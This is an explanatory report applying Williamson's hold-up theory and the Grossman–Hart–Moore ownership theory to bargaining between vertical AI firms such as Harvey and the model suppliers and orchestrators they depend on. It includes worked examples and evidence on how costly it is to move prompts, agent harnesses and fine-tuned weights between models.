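# Hold-Up and Ownership in Contracts Between Vertical AI Firms and AI Platforms

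## Who are the two parties, and what do they contract over?

The hold-up problem can arise in long-term trade between two businesses when one spends money on something worth much more inside the relationship than outside it. Once the money is spent, the other can press for better terms, because its partner can no longer leave without a loss. A business that foresees this spends less, and the two lose some of the gain they could have shared. Economists had factories and their suppliers in mind when they developed this idea and a companion theory, in which the ownership of assets decides who invests. Both apply to a newer kind of trade, between companies that sell AI products for a single profession and the larger AI companies on which those products depend.

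A *vertical AI firm* sells an AI product for one field of work, such as law, accounting, medicine or programming. According to *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), such firms have traditionally sold a bundle: they connected their software to the customer's data, laid out the steps of the work, encoded the profession's rules, produced the output, and kept the approvals and evidence needed to defend it later.

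Harvey, a legal AI company that launched in 2022, is a prominent example. Law firms and corporate legal departments use it for work ranging from litigation to mergers. A cofounder said the company had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue and 3,000 customers (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). Harvey (2026) says its users include 80% of the Am Law 100, the hundred US law firms with the highest revenue. Few vertical firms have that much to bargain with, so a platform can presumably impose on most of them any term it can impose on Harvey.

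### Two kinds of platform

An *AI platform* is a company that a vertical AI firm depends on for the model inside its product or for a way to reach its customers.

A *model supplier* sells access to a general AI model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. OpenAI is a model supplier to Harvey, which sells software to lawyers. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how Harvey runs GPT-6 Astra on court information, firm documents and case law to analyse a matter and draft from it. Harvey pays OpenAI for each call to the model and sells the finished service to the lawyer, who works in Harvey's product and doesn't need to deal with OpenAI.

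An *orchestrator* stands at the other end, between the vertical firm and its customers. Its general agent receives the user's request and decides which outside tools to call. Microsoft is an orchestrator for Harvey through Copilot Cowork, an assistant that takes a goal from a lawyer, then plans and carries out the steps across the lawyer's emails, calendar and files. Since June 2026, Cowork has been able to use Harvey while doing this work, according to Harvey's release notes (2026). A lawyer can still address Harvey by name in an ordinary Copilot chat, but in Cowork the agent does the planning, so a firm in Harvey's position needs the agent to pick it.

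The agent has other candidates. In October 2026 Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal, with more than 20 legal skills of its own and plugins from more than two dozen partners. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) lists Harvey among those partners, along with its competitors Legora and DeepJudge. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released similar legal offerings since May.

Orchestrators matter to vertical firms because they change what customers need to buy. On Hydari and Muzaffar's account, customers used to buy the whole bundle because combining separate components themselves cost more than the premium a vertical firm charged for doing it. It took labour to check that each component worked, trace errors and reconcile data formats. A general agent now does much of this work, so customers will still pay for whatever is hard for the agent to assemble, but they will pay less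 for the rest.

*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) models the relationship between developer and platform mathematically. In the model, the platform supplies the computing environment, distribution, identity systems and access to customers, while the developer supplies workflows, connections to tools, testing and knowledge of the task. Xie counts a company as an agentic platform if it hosts independent agents, distributes them to users, routes tasks to them, or coordinates several of them in one workflow.

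One company can be a supplier, an orchestrator and a competitor at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) presented a version of GPT-6 Astra configured for legal work. The announcement named Harvey and Legora as API customers able to build on it, and pitched the same product directly to law firms. By November, every business on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan could request access, according to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). Ambrogi (2026) noted in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* that the September launch also brought 26 plugins from legal software vendors into ChatGPT, and that Harvey was one of only four vendors OpenAI mentioned. OpenAI also owns shares in Harvey. It is therefore Harvey's supplier, orchestrator, investor and rival, and changing the terms in one role can serve its interest in another.

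### Three contracting patterns

Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish three ways in which vertical firms and orchestrators deal with each other.

Under *open protocols*, the vertical firm connects on public terms that are the same for every developer. The main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a public specification for linking agents to outside tools and data. A developer accepts the standard rules without negotiation and builds an MCP server, a small program that exposes its product to agents. The connectors for Google's Gemini and the open layer of OpenAI's kit for building apps inside ChatGPT also use standard public terms.

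In a *negotiated partnership*, the two companies sign their own contract but share no revenue. It can cover technical obligations, support, data use, joint marketing and how to end the arrangement. Hydari and Muzaffar's example is the link between Anthropic's Claude and CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant.

Under *revenue sharing*, the parties also split the money. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for example, charge a fee on transactions that run through a partner's agent. These arrangements have not been stable. In 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy inside ChatGPT and took a small fee from the merchant. By May 2026, when Hydari and Muzaffar wrote, OpenAI was recommending that most developers send buyers to an outside checkout instead.

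A company with a negotiated contract and a developer without one can connect to Claude through the same public standard, MCP, so the connection alone does not show which arrangement applies. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* announced more than 20 MCP connectors to legal software. The programs Claude could reach included Harvey and CoCounsel, which ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers* called perhaps the two biggest. The word "partnership" does not settle the matter either. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) used it for Harvey's February connection to Claude, which Harvey's chief executive described as "another access point to Harvey" in Legal IT Insider's *From market meltdown to strategic realignment* (2026). Either description could fit a negotiated agreement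 or a listing on standard terms.

Hydari and Muzaffar developed these patterns for orchestrators, but model supply divides in much the same way. A small developer pays the published price per token, the fragment of text that suppliers use to measure usage. A large customer can negotiate, and negotiation continues after the first order. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic was being strict about discounts once business customers had used up the tokens they had bought, while OpenAI was more flexible.

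The theories of hold-up and ownership fit negotiated partnerships and revenue sharing, because both assume two identifiable parties who strike a bargain, leave gaps in it, and renegotiate when circumstances change. A developer that connects on public terms has made no such bargain, and the platform may not even know it exists. Here Hydari and Muzaffar turn to a theory of platform power, which starts from control of the screen where users ask for work. They borrow *envelopment* from the management scholars Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne, in which a platform absorbs another product's function by drawing on the users the two share. An orchestrator can also steer its agent towards other tools, or learn from the traffic which functions are worth copying. A shared technical standard does not prevent any of this. "The interface is portable; the economic position may not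 be," they write. Nor does the orchestrator need a contract with the vertical firm to do it.

In Xie's model, by contrast, hold-up arises solely because developers invest before the platform resets fees or routing, even where anyone may join and the APIs are public. This mechanism is persuasive, since a developer on public terms can lose its investment in the same way as one with a negotiated contract. But the developer on public terms has much less protection, because it has no negotiated notice period to invoke or exit terms to enforce. The bilateral theories are most useful where the parties negotiate a contract. Such contracts probably cover a minority of vertical AI firms, since Hydari and Muzaffar consider open protocols the dominant case for these firms.

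### The basic concepts

Six terms appear in both theories. As an example with invented figures, suppose a small legal AI firm builds a connector so that Microsoft's Copilot can call its contract-review tool.

A *sunk cost* is money that no later decision can recover. The wages the firm paid lawyers to test the connector are sunk because the firm cannot get them back, even if it abandons Copilot.

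A *relationship-specific investment* is spending whose result is worth more with one partner than with any other. Tuning the connector until Copilot's planner reliably selects it is specific to Microsoft. The cost of writing a set of difficult contracts to test the tool on is also sunk, but the firm can use that set with Claude or ChatGPT too. Specificity is a matter of degree. Xie points out that a developer may be free to take all its software elsewhere and still lose most of the return, which depends on things the platform holds, such as the record of past tasks, credentials, reputation and relationships with users.

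A sunk asset's *quasi-rent* is the amount it earns in its present use beyond what it would earn in its next best use. If the connector brings in $3 million a year through Copilot and would bring in $1 million once adapted to Claude, its quasi-rent is $2 million a year. Quasi-rent differs from profit. If the connector cost $9 million and lasted three years, the firm would only break even (ignoring interest), but two thirds of each year's income would still be quasi-rent. Once the firm has invested, a partner can try to take the quasi-rent, which economists call *hold-up*.

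A party's *outside option* is what it would get if it stopped dealing with its partner. Harvey's outside option against OpenAI includes using models from Anthropic and Google. It has routed customers' work through those models for years, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*. Platforms have outside options too. If Harvey left Copilot, Microsoft could send the same work to Legora or to its own legal skills.

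An *incomplete contract* does not specify what happens in every circumstance. For example, the firm's agreement with Microsoft might specify exactly how Copilot calls the connector but not what happens if Microsoft releases its own contract-review skill.

*Integration* brings both parties' assets under one owner, who either buys the other side's asset or builds one. Harvey took a step in this direction in 2026 with Tenet, a legal model it made by further training Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese startup Moonshot lets others download and modify. But Harvey called Tenet a research preview and described production as a goal, and OpenAI's later account, published on 23 September, describes Harvey running on GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's conclusion that Harvey had "stopped renting" the thing its business depends on was therefore premature. Owning the model would still leave Harvey with a counterparty,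 because Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that offer the model as a service and earn more than $20 million in a year. Platforms can integrate too, as Microsoft does when it builds legal skills, the vertical firm's asset, for Copilot.

### Where the theories come from

Both theories start from a question the economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* in 1937, which was why firms exist if markets can coordinate production through prices. He answered that searching for trading partners, bargaining and enforcing agreements are costly, and that a firm takes over an activity when managing it costs less. He left open which kinds of trade make markets costly to use. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian in 1978, and Oliver Williamson in a 1979 article and in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* in 1985, pointed to relationship-specific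 investment and the hold-up it invites. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, focused on ownership. They argued that an asset's owner decides its use wherever the contract is incomplete, and that anticipating this affects what each side invests beforehand. Xie's model of AI platforms builds on this work on ownership. Hydari and Muzaffar apply both theories to vertical AI firms in an appendix, where the two lead to similar advice through different reasoning.

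## How does a sunk investment hand bargaining power to the other side?

Coase left open which trades are too costly to make through the market. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, answered that a trade becomes too costly when three conditions hold together. If any one is missing, the other two do little harm.

*Bounded rationality* means that people try to act rationally but can't foresee or think through everything that might happen. Every complex contract therefore has gaps, which are questions the parties haven't settled when they sign.

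*Opportunism* is "self-interest seeking with guile". It includes lying and stealing, but more often it means hiding or distorting information. If nobody behaved this way, gaps in a contract would matter little. Each side could promise that, if something unexpected happened, it would do whatever was best for the two of them jointly, and the other could rely on that promise.

Relationship-specific investment creates what Williamson calls *asset specificity*. Without it, a business whose partner behaved badly could leave at no cost.

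In *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979), Williamson assumed only that some people are more opportunistic than others and that it is hard to tell in advance which ones. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he also credited people with "feasible foresight". A legal AI firm, for example, can't list everything a platform might do in three years' time, but it can see that it will be exposed and decide not to invest.

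### Four kinds of specific asset

Williamson's 1985 book distinguishes four kinds of specificity and expects a different remedy for each.

*Site specificity* arises when two facilities are placed side by side to save on transport and inventory. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* (Hart, 1989) gives the example of a power station next to the coal mine that will supply it. Moving either one later would cost too much, so Williamson expects one owner for both.

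Equipment shaped for one buyer's product, such as the dies that stamp a car's body panels, has *physical specificity*. Because dies can be moved, the buyer can own them and let suppliers compete to use them. If the chosen supplier becomes difficult, the buyer can take the dies back and reopen the bidding.

*Human specificity* comes from what people learn by working with a particular partner or machine. Williamson cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs fail in Hungary for a year while an identical one worked in Germany. The Hungarians lacked know-how that nobody had written down. When knowledge is specific in this way, Williamson expects a business to employ the people who have it rather than contract with them.

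*Dedicated assets* are general-purpose capacity that a supplier adds for one large customer. Other buyers could use it, but the supplier would have too much of it if that customer left. Williamson expects the two businesses to stay separate and the customer to put something of its own at risk in return.

A connector tuned to one platform's agent is most like the dies, but the remedy for dies would probably work less well. Microsoft could own the connector's code and invite another company to run it, but the engineers and lawyers who know how to make it reliable would still work for the firm that built it.

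### From many partners to one

Before it invests, a business may have many possible partners, and competition among them keeps the terms fair. Once it has made a specific investment with one of them, the others can no longer match what that partner offers, because the business would lose part of the investment's value by switching. Williamson calls this change from many possible partners to one the *fundamental transformation*. It also affects what happens when the contract comes up for renewal, since rivals may bid again but no longer on equal terms.

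Specificity can also build up after signing. The two sides' staff develop a shared shorthand, learn each other's habits and come to trust particular people, and all of this loses its value if the relationship ends. A legal AI firm that begins with a simple connector may therefore be much more dependent on the platform after two years, even though it never decided to make a large specific investment.

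The transformation usually affects both sides, because a buyer who has come to rely on a specialised supplier can't replace it cheaply either. The side that would lose less if the relationship ended therefore has more bargaining power.

### The printing press

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the danger with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day, so the owner breaks even.

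If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is therefore $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day. But a second publisher would pay up to $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands, so the first publisher can't push the price below that. It can take at most $5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day, which Klein and colleagues call the *appropriable* quasi-rent. Without the second publisher, the first could take the whole $3,000.

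At $3,500 a day the owner would keep the press running, because the $2,000 left after running costs is more than the $1,000 from moving it. But that $2,000 covers only half the purchase cost, so an owner who had expected that price would never have bought the press.

The press owner can also threaten the publisher. A newspaper that can't print tonight loses the day's sales, so the owner might claim the press has broken down and ask for more money. Even a threat to remove the press illegally is credible, since the publisher would lose heavily before a court could act. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, whose printing is less urgent and can be done anywhere in the country, generally don't.

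According to Klein and colleagues, businesses prepare for hold-up by keeping standby facilities and larger stocks, and by making fewer specific investments. Businesses use up resources or forgo gains when they take these precautions, whereas hold-up that nobody prepared for would just move money from one business to another.

### A legal AI firm's decision

The same reasoning applies to a legal AI firm deciding whether to build an integration with a platform. Suppose, with invented figures, that the integration costs $7 million to build. It would be worth $10 million to the two companies together, but only $2 million if the firm took it to another platform. The platform has no outside option, so it gets nothing from the integration if the firm leaves. The two companies would jointly gain 10 − 7 = $3 million from the integration, so together they should want it built.

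Once the firm has spent the $7 million, the money no longer affects the bargaining. If talks break down, the firm has $2 million and the platform has nothing. If they agree, they have $10 million between them. Staying together is therefore worth an extra $8 million, and if they split this equally, the firm receives

2 + (10 − 2)/2 = $6 million.

The platform gets the other $4 million. The firm has spent $7 million to receive $6 million, a loss of $1 million. The firm can foresee this, so it doesn't build, and the two companies forgo a joint gain of $3 million. The platform ends up with nothing instead of a share of that gain.

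The equal split is a common assumption. *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025), which puts Williamson's verbal argument into mathematical form, also gives each side its outside option plus half of the gain that remains after bargaining. The firm would break even if it got five eighths of the $8 million instead of half. It would also break even with an equal split if the integration were worth $4 million elsewhere, since 4 + (10 − 4)/2 = 7.

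Real platforms often have alternatives, which would reduce the firm's payoff in this example. If the platform could earn $1 million by using a competitor's tool, the firm would receive only 2 + (10 − 2 − 1)/2 = $5.5 million.

Agreeing on the division beforehand may not protect the firm, because the platform could still reduce what the firm earns without changing the agreed price. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that a platform can keep the revenue-sharing percentage the same while sending more of the traffic to another partner. A contract that guaranteed the firm $8 million would persuade it to build, but the contract would have to rule out every such move, and bounded rationality makes that impossible.

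### Why paying in advance may not help

The platform could instead pay the firm before it builds. An advance of $2 million would turn the firm's $1 million loss into a $1 million gain and reduce the platform's gain from $4 million to $2 million. Any advance between $1 million and $4 million would leave neither side worse off than if the firm built nothing.

If the firm receives the $2 million unconditionally, it does best to keep the money and build nothing, because building the integration costs $7 million and brings in only $6 million. The platform must therefore make the payment conditional on the investment, and a court must be able to verify that the firm has made it. Verification is easy in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, because the buyer pays a supplier for acquiring an asset such as a machine, and anyone can check whether the machine is there.

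A court could check that a connector exists, but would find it much harder to judge whether lawyers had tested it thoroughly. Suppose the firm could build a crude version for $1 million, worth $2 million with this platform and nothing elsewhere. The firm would get $1 million of that value in later bargaining, which would cover its cost. If the contract promises a $2 million advance for "a working connector", the firm ends up with $2 million after costs from the crude version and only $1 million from the thoroughly tested one, so it builds the crude one. The platform has then paid $2 million for something that brings it $1 million, and if it foresees this, it won't offer the advance.

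Invoices would help only partly, because they show how much the firm spent but not how well. An advance payment therefore works best for investments that outsiders can inspect, such as server capacity reserved for one customer, and much less well for care, judgement and learning.

A supplier who gets neither an advance nor any other protection will ask for a higher price to cover the risk, or choose a general-purpose technology instead. Williamson concludes that a buyer shouldn't expect a low price from a supplier who has no safeguards.

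### Haggling after the contract

Williamson was also concerned with what happens when circumstances change after both sides have invested. In his Nobel lecture, he contrasted his approach with theories that focus on incentives before signing, and he counted the property-rights theory among them. He thought the main purpose of economic organisation was adaptation. Prices are good at guiding adjustments that each business can make alone, but some changes require two businesses to adjust together.

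Suppose the platform changes how its agent calls outside tools. Updating the connector would cost the legal AI firm $1 million and add $3 million to the two companies' joint value. Both want the update, but each wants most of the $2 million net gain and has reason to exaggerate its own costs, so they may argue for months. Williamson adds that a business may not mention a good idea if it expects the argument to use up the gain.

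He expected changes in quantity to cause less trouble than changes in price. A customer who can't buy a specialised component elsewhere has no obvious reason to lie about needing fewer of them, whereas any price rise benefits one side at the other's expense. Price changes can still work if they follow from an outside event that both sides can verify, such as a rise in the cost of copper. By this test, a legal AI firm and an orchestrator could sensibly link the fee between them to the token prices of an independent model supplier. A similar clause would give the firm little protection in a contract with the model supplier itself, because the supplier sets those prices.

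Ellingsen and Miettinen treat haggling as destroying part of the gain from staying together. If haggling destroys a quarter of the $8 million in the earlier example, $6 million remains to divide. The firm then receives $5 million (2 + 3) and loses $2 million instead of $1 million, while the joint gain falls from $3 million to $1 million. If haggling destroys more than three eighths, no joint gain is left, and even a perfectly verifiable advance payment couldn't make the integration worthwhile.

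### From market to hierarchy

Williamson's remedy is to match the form of organisation to the degree of specificity. Businesses can buy standard goods on the open market, because either side can easily go elsewhere. As specificity rises, they need a long-term contract with procedures for dealing with change, such as arbitration, which preserves a relationship better than a lawsuit does. When specificity is very high and the trade recurs often, he expects *hierarchy*, his term for integration, where a manager can settle disputes by instruction. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for integration, because it leaves more gaps in the contract for the parties to fill.

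Klein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Their argument depends on what they call their crucial assumption, that as the appropriable quasi-rent grows, the cost of writing and enforcing contracts rises faster than the cost of owning the asset.

Williamson's 1985 book makes the comparison with cost curves, as in this invented example. Let *k* measure specificity from 0 to 1. Managing the trade across a market costs 1 + 4*k*, while managing it inside one company costs 3 + *k*. Bureaucracy makes the company more expensive when *k* is 0, but its costs rise more slowly as *k* increases. The two costs are equal when *k* = 2/3, and above that common ownership is cheaper.

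An outside supplier may also produce more cheaply because it serves many customers. If making the product in-house adds 2(1 − *k*) to the production cost, the switching point moves up to *k* = 0.8. At *k* = 0.7, for example, managing the trade costs 3.7 in-house and 3.8 with a supplier, but the extra production cost of 0.6 makes buying cheaper overall.

This penalty is probably large for a vertical AI firm that builds its own general agent. Hydari and Muzaffar observe that the same planning engine can serve accounting, law and healthcare, so an orchestrator can spread the engine's cost over far more customers than a legal AI firm could. By Williamson's reasoning, the vertical firm might do better to stay dependent on the orchestrator even when the risk of hold-up is considerable.

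Integration also has drawbacks. Williamson considers a buyer who acquires a supplier and promises to intervene only when doing so would raise their joint profit. If the buyer kept that promise, the merged company could never do worse than the two separate ones, and a single company could run everything. But the owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself. Because the supplier's managers know this, they have less reason to control costs or look after the equipment. Hart objected that Williamson never explained precisely how common ownership reduces opportunism.

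### Monopoly and competition

Klein and colleagues distinguish hold-up from monopoly pricing by the source of the bargaining power. A monopoly rent comes from keeping rivals out of a market. An appropriable quasi-rent comes from the cost of moving an asset after it is installed, so it can exist even in a market that anyone may enter. Conversely, if a law limited the number of printing presses but owners could move them between customers at no cost, the owners would earn a monopoly rent and no quasi-rent.

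The two also affect investment differently. Suppose the platform in the earlier example is the only worthwhile route to customers and charges a fixed fee of $3 million, which it announces in advance and can't change. The firm keeps $7 million of the $10 million, which just covers its costs, so it is willing to build. Without a binding fee, the platform would take $4 million after the firm had built. The firm foresees this and doesn't build, so the platform earns nothing. A platform may therefore earn more by giving up its power to raise the fee later.

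Klein and colleagues also set aside a pricing problem that arises when two companies in a chain both have market power. If a model supplier adds a large margin and the legal AI firm adds another, the lawyer may pay more than the price that would maximise the two companies' joint profit. A merger or a sufficiently detailed contract could solve this problem, which can arise even if neither company has sunk an investment.

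Ordinary competition can also destroy the value of a sunk investment. If Legora releases a better contract-review tool and lawyers switch to it, Harvey's tool loses value on every platform. Harvey may regret building it, but no partner has used Harvey's dependence to extract better terms.

The hardest case to classify is a platform that launches its own contract-review tool to compete with a legal AI firm's. If lawyers can choose freely and prefer the platform's tool, the firm has lost to a better product. It is hold-up if the platform exploits the firm's dependence, either by having its agent stop calling the firm's tool where that tool still does the job better, or by threatening to do so unless the firm accepts a higher fee. The firm's revenue could fall by the same amount in either case, so the fall alone doesn't show which has happened.

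## Which investments can an AI platform expropriate, and how?

The most a platform can take from any one investment is its quasi-rent, which here is the cost of adapting the investment to the best alternative platform, plus any value that adapting can't restore. Suppose a legal AI firm has spent $2 million on prompts, the written instructions that steer a model. If the firm could adapt them to a rival platform's model for $60,000 with no loss of quality, its current platform could extract at most $60,000 by charging more than the rival.

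By this measure a vertical firm's investments differ widely. Roughly in order, from those that lose most to those that lose least, they are:

| Investment | What the firm loses by changing platform |
|---|---|
| Work on one orchestrator's ranking | Nearly everything, including its record of completed tasks |
| Fine-tuned weights that the supplier hosts | The weights, though not the examples used to train them |
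| Partner staff | Their knowledge of one platform's people and procedures |
| Identity and permission integration | The links to one platform's accounts and access rules |
| Agent code tuned to one model | Anything from very little to half its performance |
| Tool schemas (descriptions that tell an agent how to call a tool) | The wording and format chosen for one agent |
| Prompts tuned to one model | Often a few points of accuracy, or the labour of rewriting |
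| Evaluation sets and domain data | Almost nothing, if the firm holds its own copies |
| Customer trust and accountability assets | Almost nothing, if customers deal with the firm directly |

Researchers have measured the losses for prompts, agent code and fine-tuned weights, but the ranking of the other rows is based on reasoning, mostly from Hydari and Muzaffar and from Xie.

### Prompts

The largest measured losses come from comparing a prompt tuned for another model with the best one available for the new model. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search to find the best prompt for each of several models on a set of short programming problems. OpenAI's o3 solved 92% of the problems with the prompt tuned for the older GPT-4o and 98% with its own. Llama 3.1 70B solved 69% with GPT-5's prompt and 79% with its own.

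A firm that never tuned its prompts so thoroughly has less to lose. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) instead compared each model's performance on borrowed prompts with its ordinary performance. Across 11 models, a prompt tuned for one model lowered another's accuracy on a test of logical inference by an average of 1.4%. The benefit of tuning didn't transfer to other models, but the borrowed prompts did little harm.

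Companies that have moved real products to new models report similarly modest losses. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the experience of Tursio, which makes a search tool for company databases. Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Rewriting them raised the pass rate on GPT-4.1 to 100%. All three models came from OpenAI, so the prompts failed tests and needed rewriting even though Tursio had not changed supplier.

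Verint, whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million customer-service chats a month, considered other suppliers when Claude 3 Haiku neared retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the company tried to rewrite its prompt for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. None was clearly better than its existing prompt. The output format was a harder requirement to meet, and Verint rejected two open models from OpenAI because they couldn't produce it consistently.

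*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, by Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon (2026), estimates that adapting prompts takes about 60 person-days per model by hand and two with the team's automated tool. The 60-day figure is probably rough, since it is the same for all five models listed. The description of the task carried over well, but output schemas and each provider's formatting needed work. An expert's rewriting raised a score that penalises wrong and missing answers from 75.1% to 76.6% on Nova Lite, but did not improve it on the stronger Nova Premier (77.5% before, 77.4% after).

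If a person-day costs $1,000, automation reduces what a supplier could extract through these prompts from $60,000 to $2,000. The firm's past spending on the prompts hasn't changed, but the firm is now much less dependent on the supplier.

When a model changes, testing may cost a firm more than rewriting. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. Newer models whose average scores rose, by as much as 7.3 points, could still be reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. A legal AI firm whose customers rely on it to catch a particular kind of clause would therefore have to test for that clause again, however high the new model's average score.

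### Agent code

An agent needs a *harness*, the code around the model that presents its tools, returns error messages and controls when to retry or stop. A harness that works well with one model can work badly with another. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 difficult command-line tasks in several harnesses. In the PI harness, Claude completed 30% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 60%. In OpenHands, Claude completed 57% and GPT-6 Astra completed 49%.

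A firm that had built its product on the PI harness and GPT-6 Astra would lose half its completed tasks if it changed only the model. If it also switched to the OpenHands harness, its completion rate would fall by only about three percentage points. The firm's harness is specific to the model, but the firm can pay to replace it, and the cost of doing so limits how much the model supplier can take.

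Some of the work may be small, such as a developer adding a default time limit on commands for models that don't set their own. PI has no default limit, so when a command hangs, the model gets no error message to react to. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own limits.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) suggests that most pairings of a model with a harness matter less. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on software repairs, and reran unchanged setups to see how much results varied by chance. On the hardest tasks, changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as a rerun did, 13% at the median. On a larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses. But one harness trailed by eight to nine points with one model and led by 14 with another, so a firm can't assume that its pairing is harmless.

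Better models may also need less help from a harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that OpenHands' advantage over a minimal harness shrank from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the pattern was less regular for DeepSeek's models. The gaps that Li and colleagues found with much newer models suggest that harder tasks can make models depend on the harness again.

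The amount of code developers change is another measure. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined 3,931 changes developers made in public code repositories because a supplier had retired a model. The median change added six lines to an application with only prompts, 63 to one with agents, 155 to one that retrieved documents, and 693 to one with a fine-tuned model. The last figure comes from only 62 cases, and in a sample that two people checked by hand, all three of the more complex types needed between 224 and 411 lines. Most of these developers moved to the same supplier's next model, and changing supplier would probably take more work.

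### Fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning trains a model further on the firm's own examples, changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This often produces an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that works with one base model. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) explains that a firm can't apply an adapter to a different model without retraining, and that it may no longer have the original training data.

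*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) describes a significant drop in performance when developers reuse an old adapter on a new version of the same model, and *ReLoRA* (2026) found that the drop depends on what the update changed. All three papers offer ways to carry adapters over, but these methods require access to the model's weights, which a customer usually lacks when its supplier hosts the tuned model.

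OpenAI's customers now face this problem. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it. According to a company email that a customer posted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, existing users can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. They can still use their training examples elsewhere, but not the tuned weights. A firm that tunes a downloadable model, as Harvey did with Tenet, can keep both.

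### Work for one orchestrator

Hydari and Muzaffar apply Williamson's argument to what a vertical firm does to accommodate an orchestrator. The firm may rewrite its tool schemas to suit the agent's planner, fit its permissions to the orchestrator's identity system, assign staff to manage the partnership, join in the orchestrator's marketing, and adjust its product to rank well when the agent chooses tools. They advise firms to be cautious about all of these.

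Some of this work is easier to move to another platform than the rest. Another agent can read a tool schema written to a public standard such as MCP, even if different wording would suit its planner better. Staff who have spent two years with Microsoft's partner team still know how to run a partnership, but they would have to learn Anthropic's procedures and contacts. A high ranking in Copilot has no value in Claude. Xie notes that a shared protocol doesn't carry over a user's permission to move stored memory.

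In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur also expect lock-in to come from what builds up around the model, such as a customer's stored memory, document indexes and working routines, rather than from model supply. They consider models largely interchangeable and easy to switch between, partly because routing software can send the same request to any supplier.

The argument is about businesses that buy AI, but it also matters for vertical firms. A law firm that keeps its files and routines in Copilot may refuse to move with its contract-review tool if the tool's maker switches to Claude. The maker then depends on Microsoft even if all of its own software is portable.

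### What the firm can take with it

Hydari and Muzaffar recommend investing most heavily in assets that remain useful with any orchestrator and when customers come directly. They name domain data, customer trust, ways of testing quality, and accountability assets such as evidence trails and professional review. For example, an auditor needs the same record of how a conclusion was reached no matter which model drafted it.

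Evaluation sets keep their value and also make a firm's other investments less specific to its current supplier. Verint's staff had to judge a sample of answers by hand only once for each test set, and could then use the results to calibrate automatic scoring for every candidate model. Better tests let a firm find out faster whether a rival supplier's model is good enough, which limits what its current supplier can demand.

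A firm can still lose portable assets if it stores them only on the platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its Evals platform, where developers stored and ran tests. OpenAI published a way to move to another tool, so firms that acted in time could keep their tests. Evidence trails are harder to recover if they accumulate in the orchestrator's logs and the vertical firm never had a copy.

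### How a platform can take value

The simplest way for a supplier to expropriate a customer's investment is to charge more. It can raise the price per token, end a discount, or lower the customer's rate limit (the number of requests the customer may send in a given time) and charge to restore it. Anthropic's strictness about discounts, which The Information reported, shows how a supplier can change its price after a customer has come to depend on it. But a supplier might do the same to every customer when demand is high. Better evidence of hold-up would be that existing customers paid more than a new customer with similar needs and a free choice of supplier.

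**Access to models.** A supplier can also refuse or delay access to its models. Model suppliers have withdrawn models from Windsurf and Cursor, two makers of AI coding tools. A delay can hurt a firm even if its old model still works, since competitors with the new one can offer customers a better product.

**Retirement.** Suppliers routinely retire models, and the evidence on this is much better. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of their changes after the retired model had shut down. The people who checked the sample classed 40% of these late changes, or about a third of all changes, as repairs to a working product, so the 82% is not the share of applications that broke. Developers seem to be late less often when they get more notice. They were late in 79% to 98% of cases when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 14% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants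 API.

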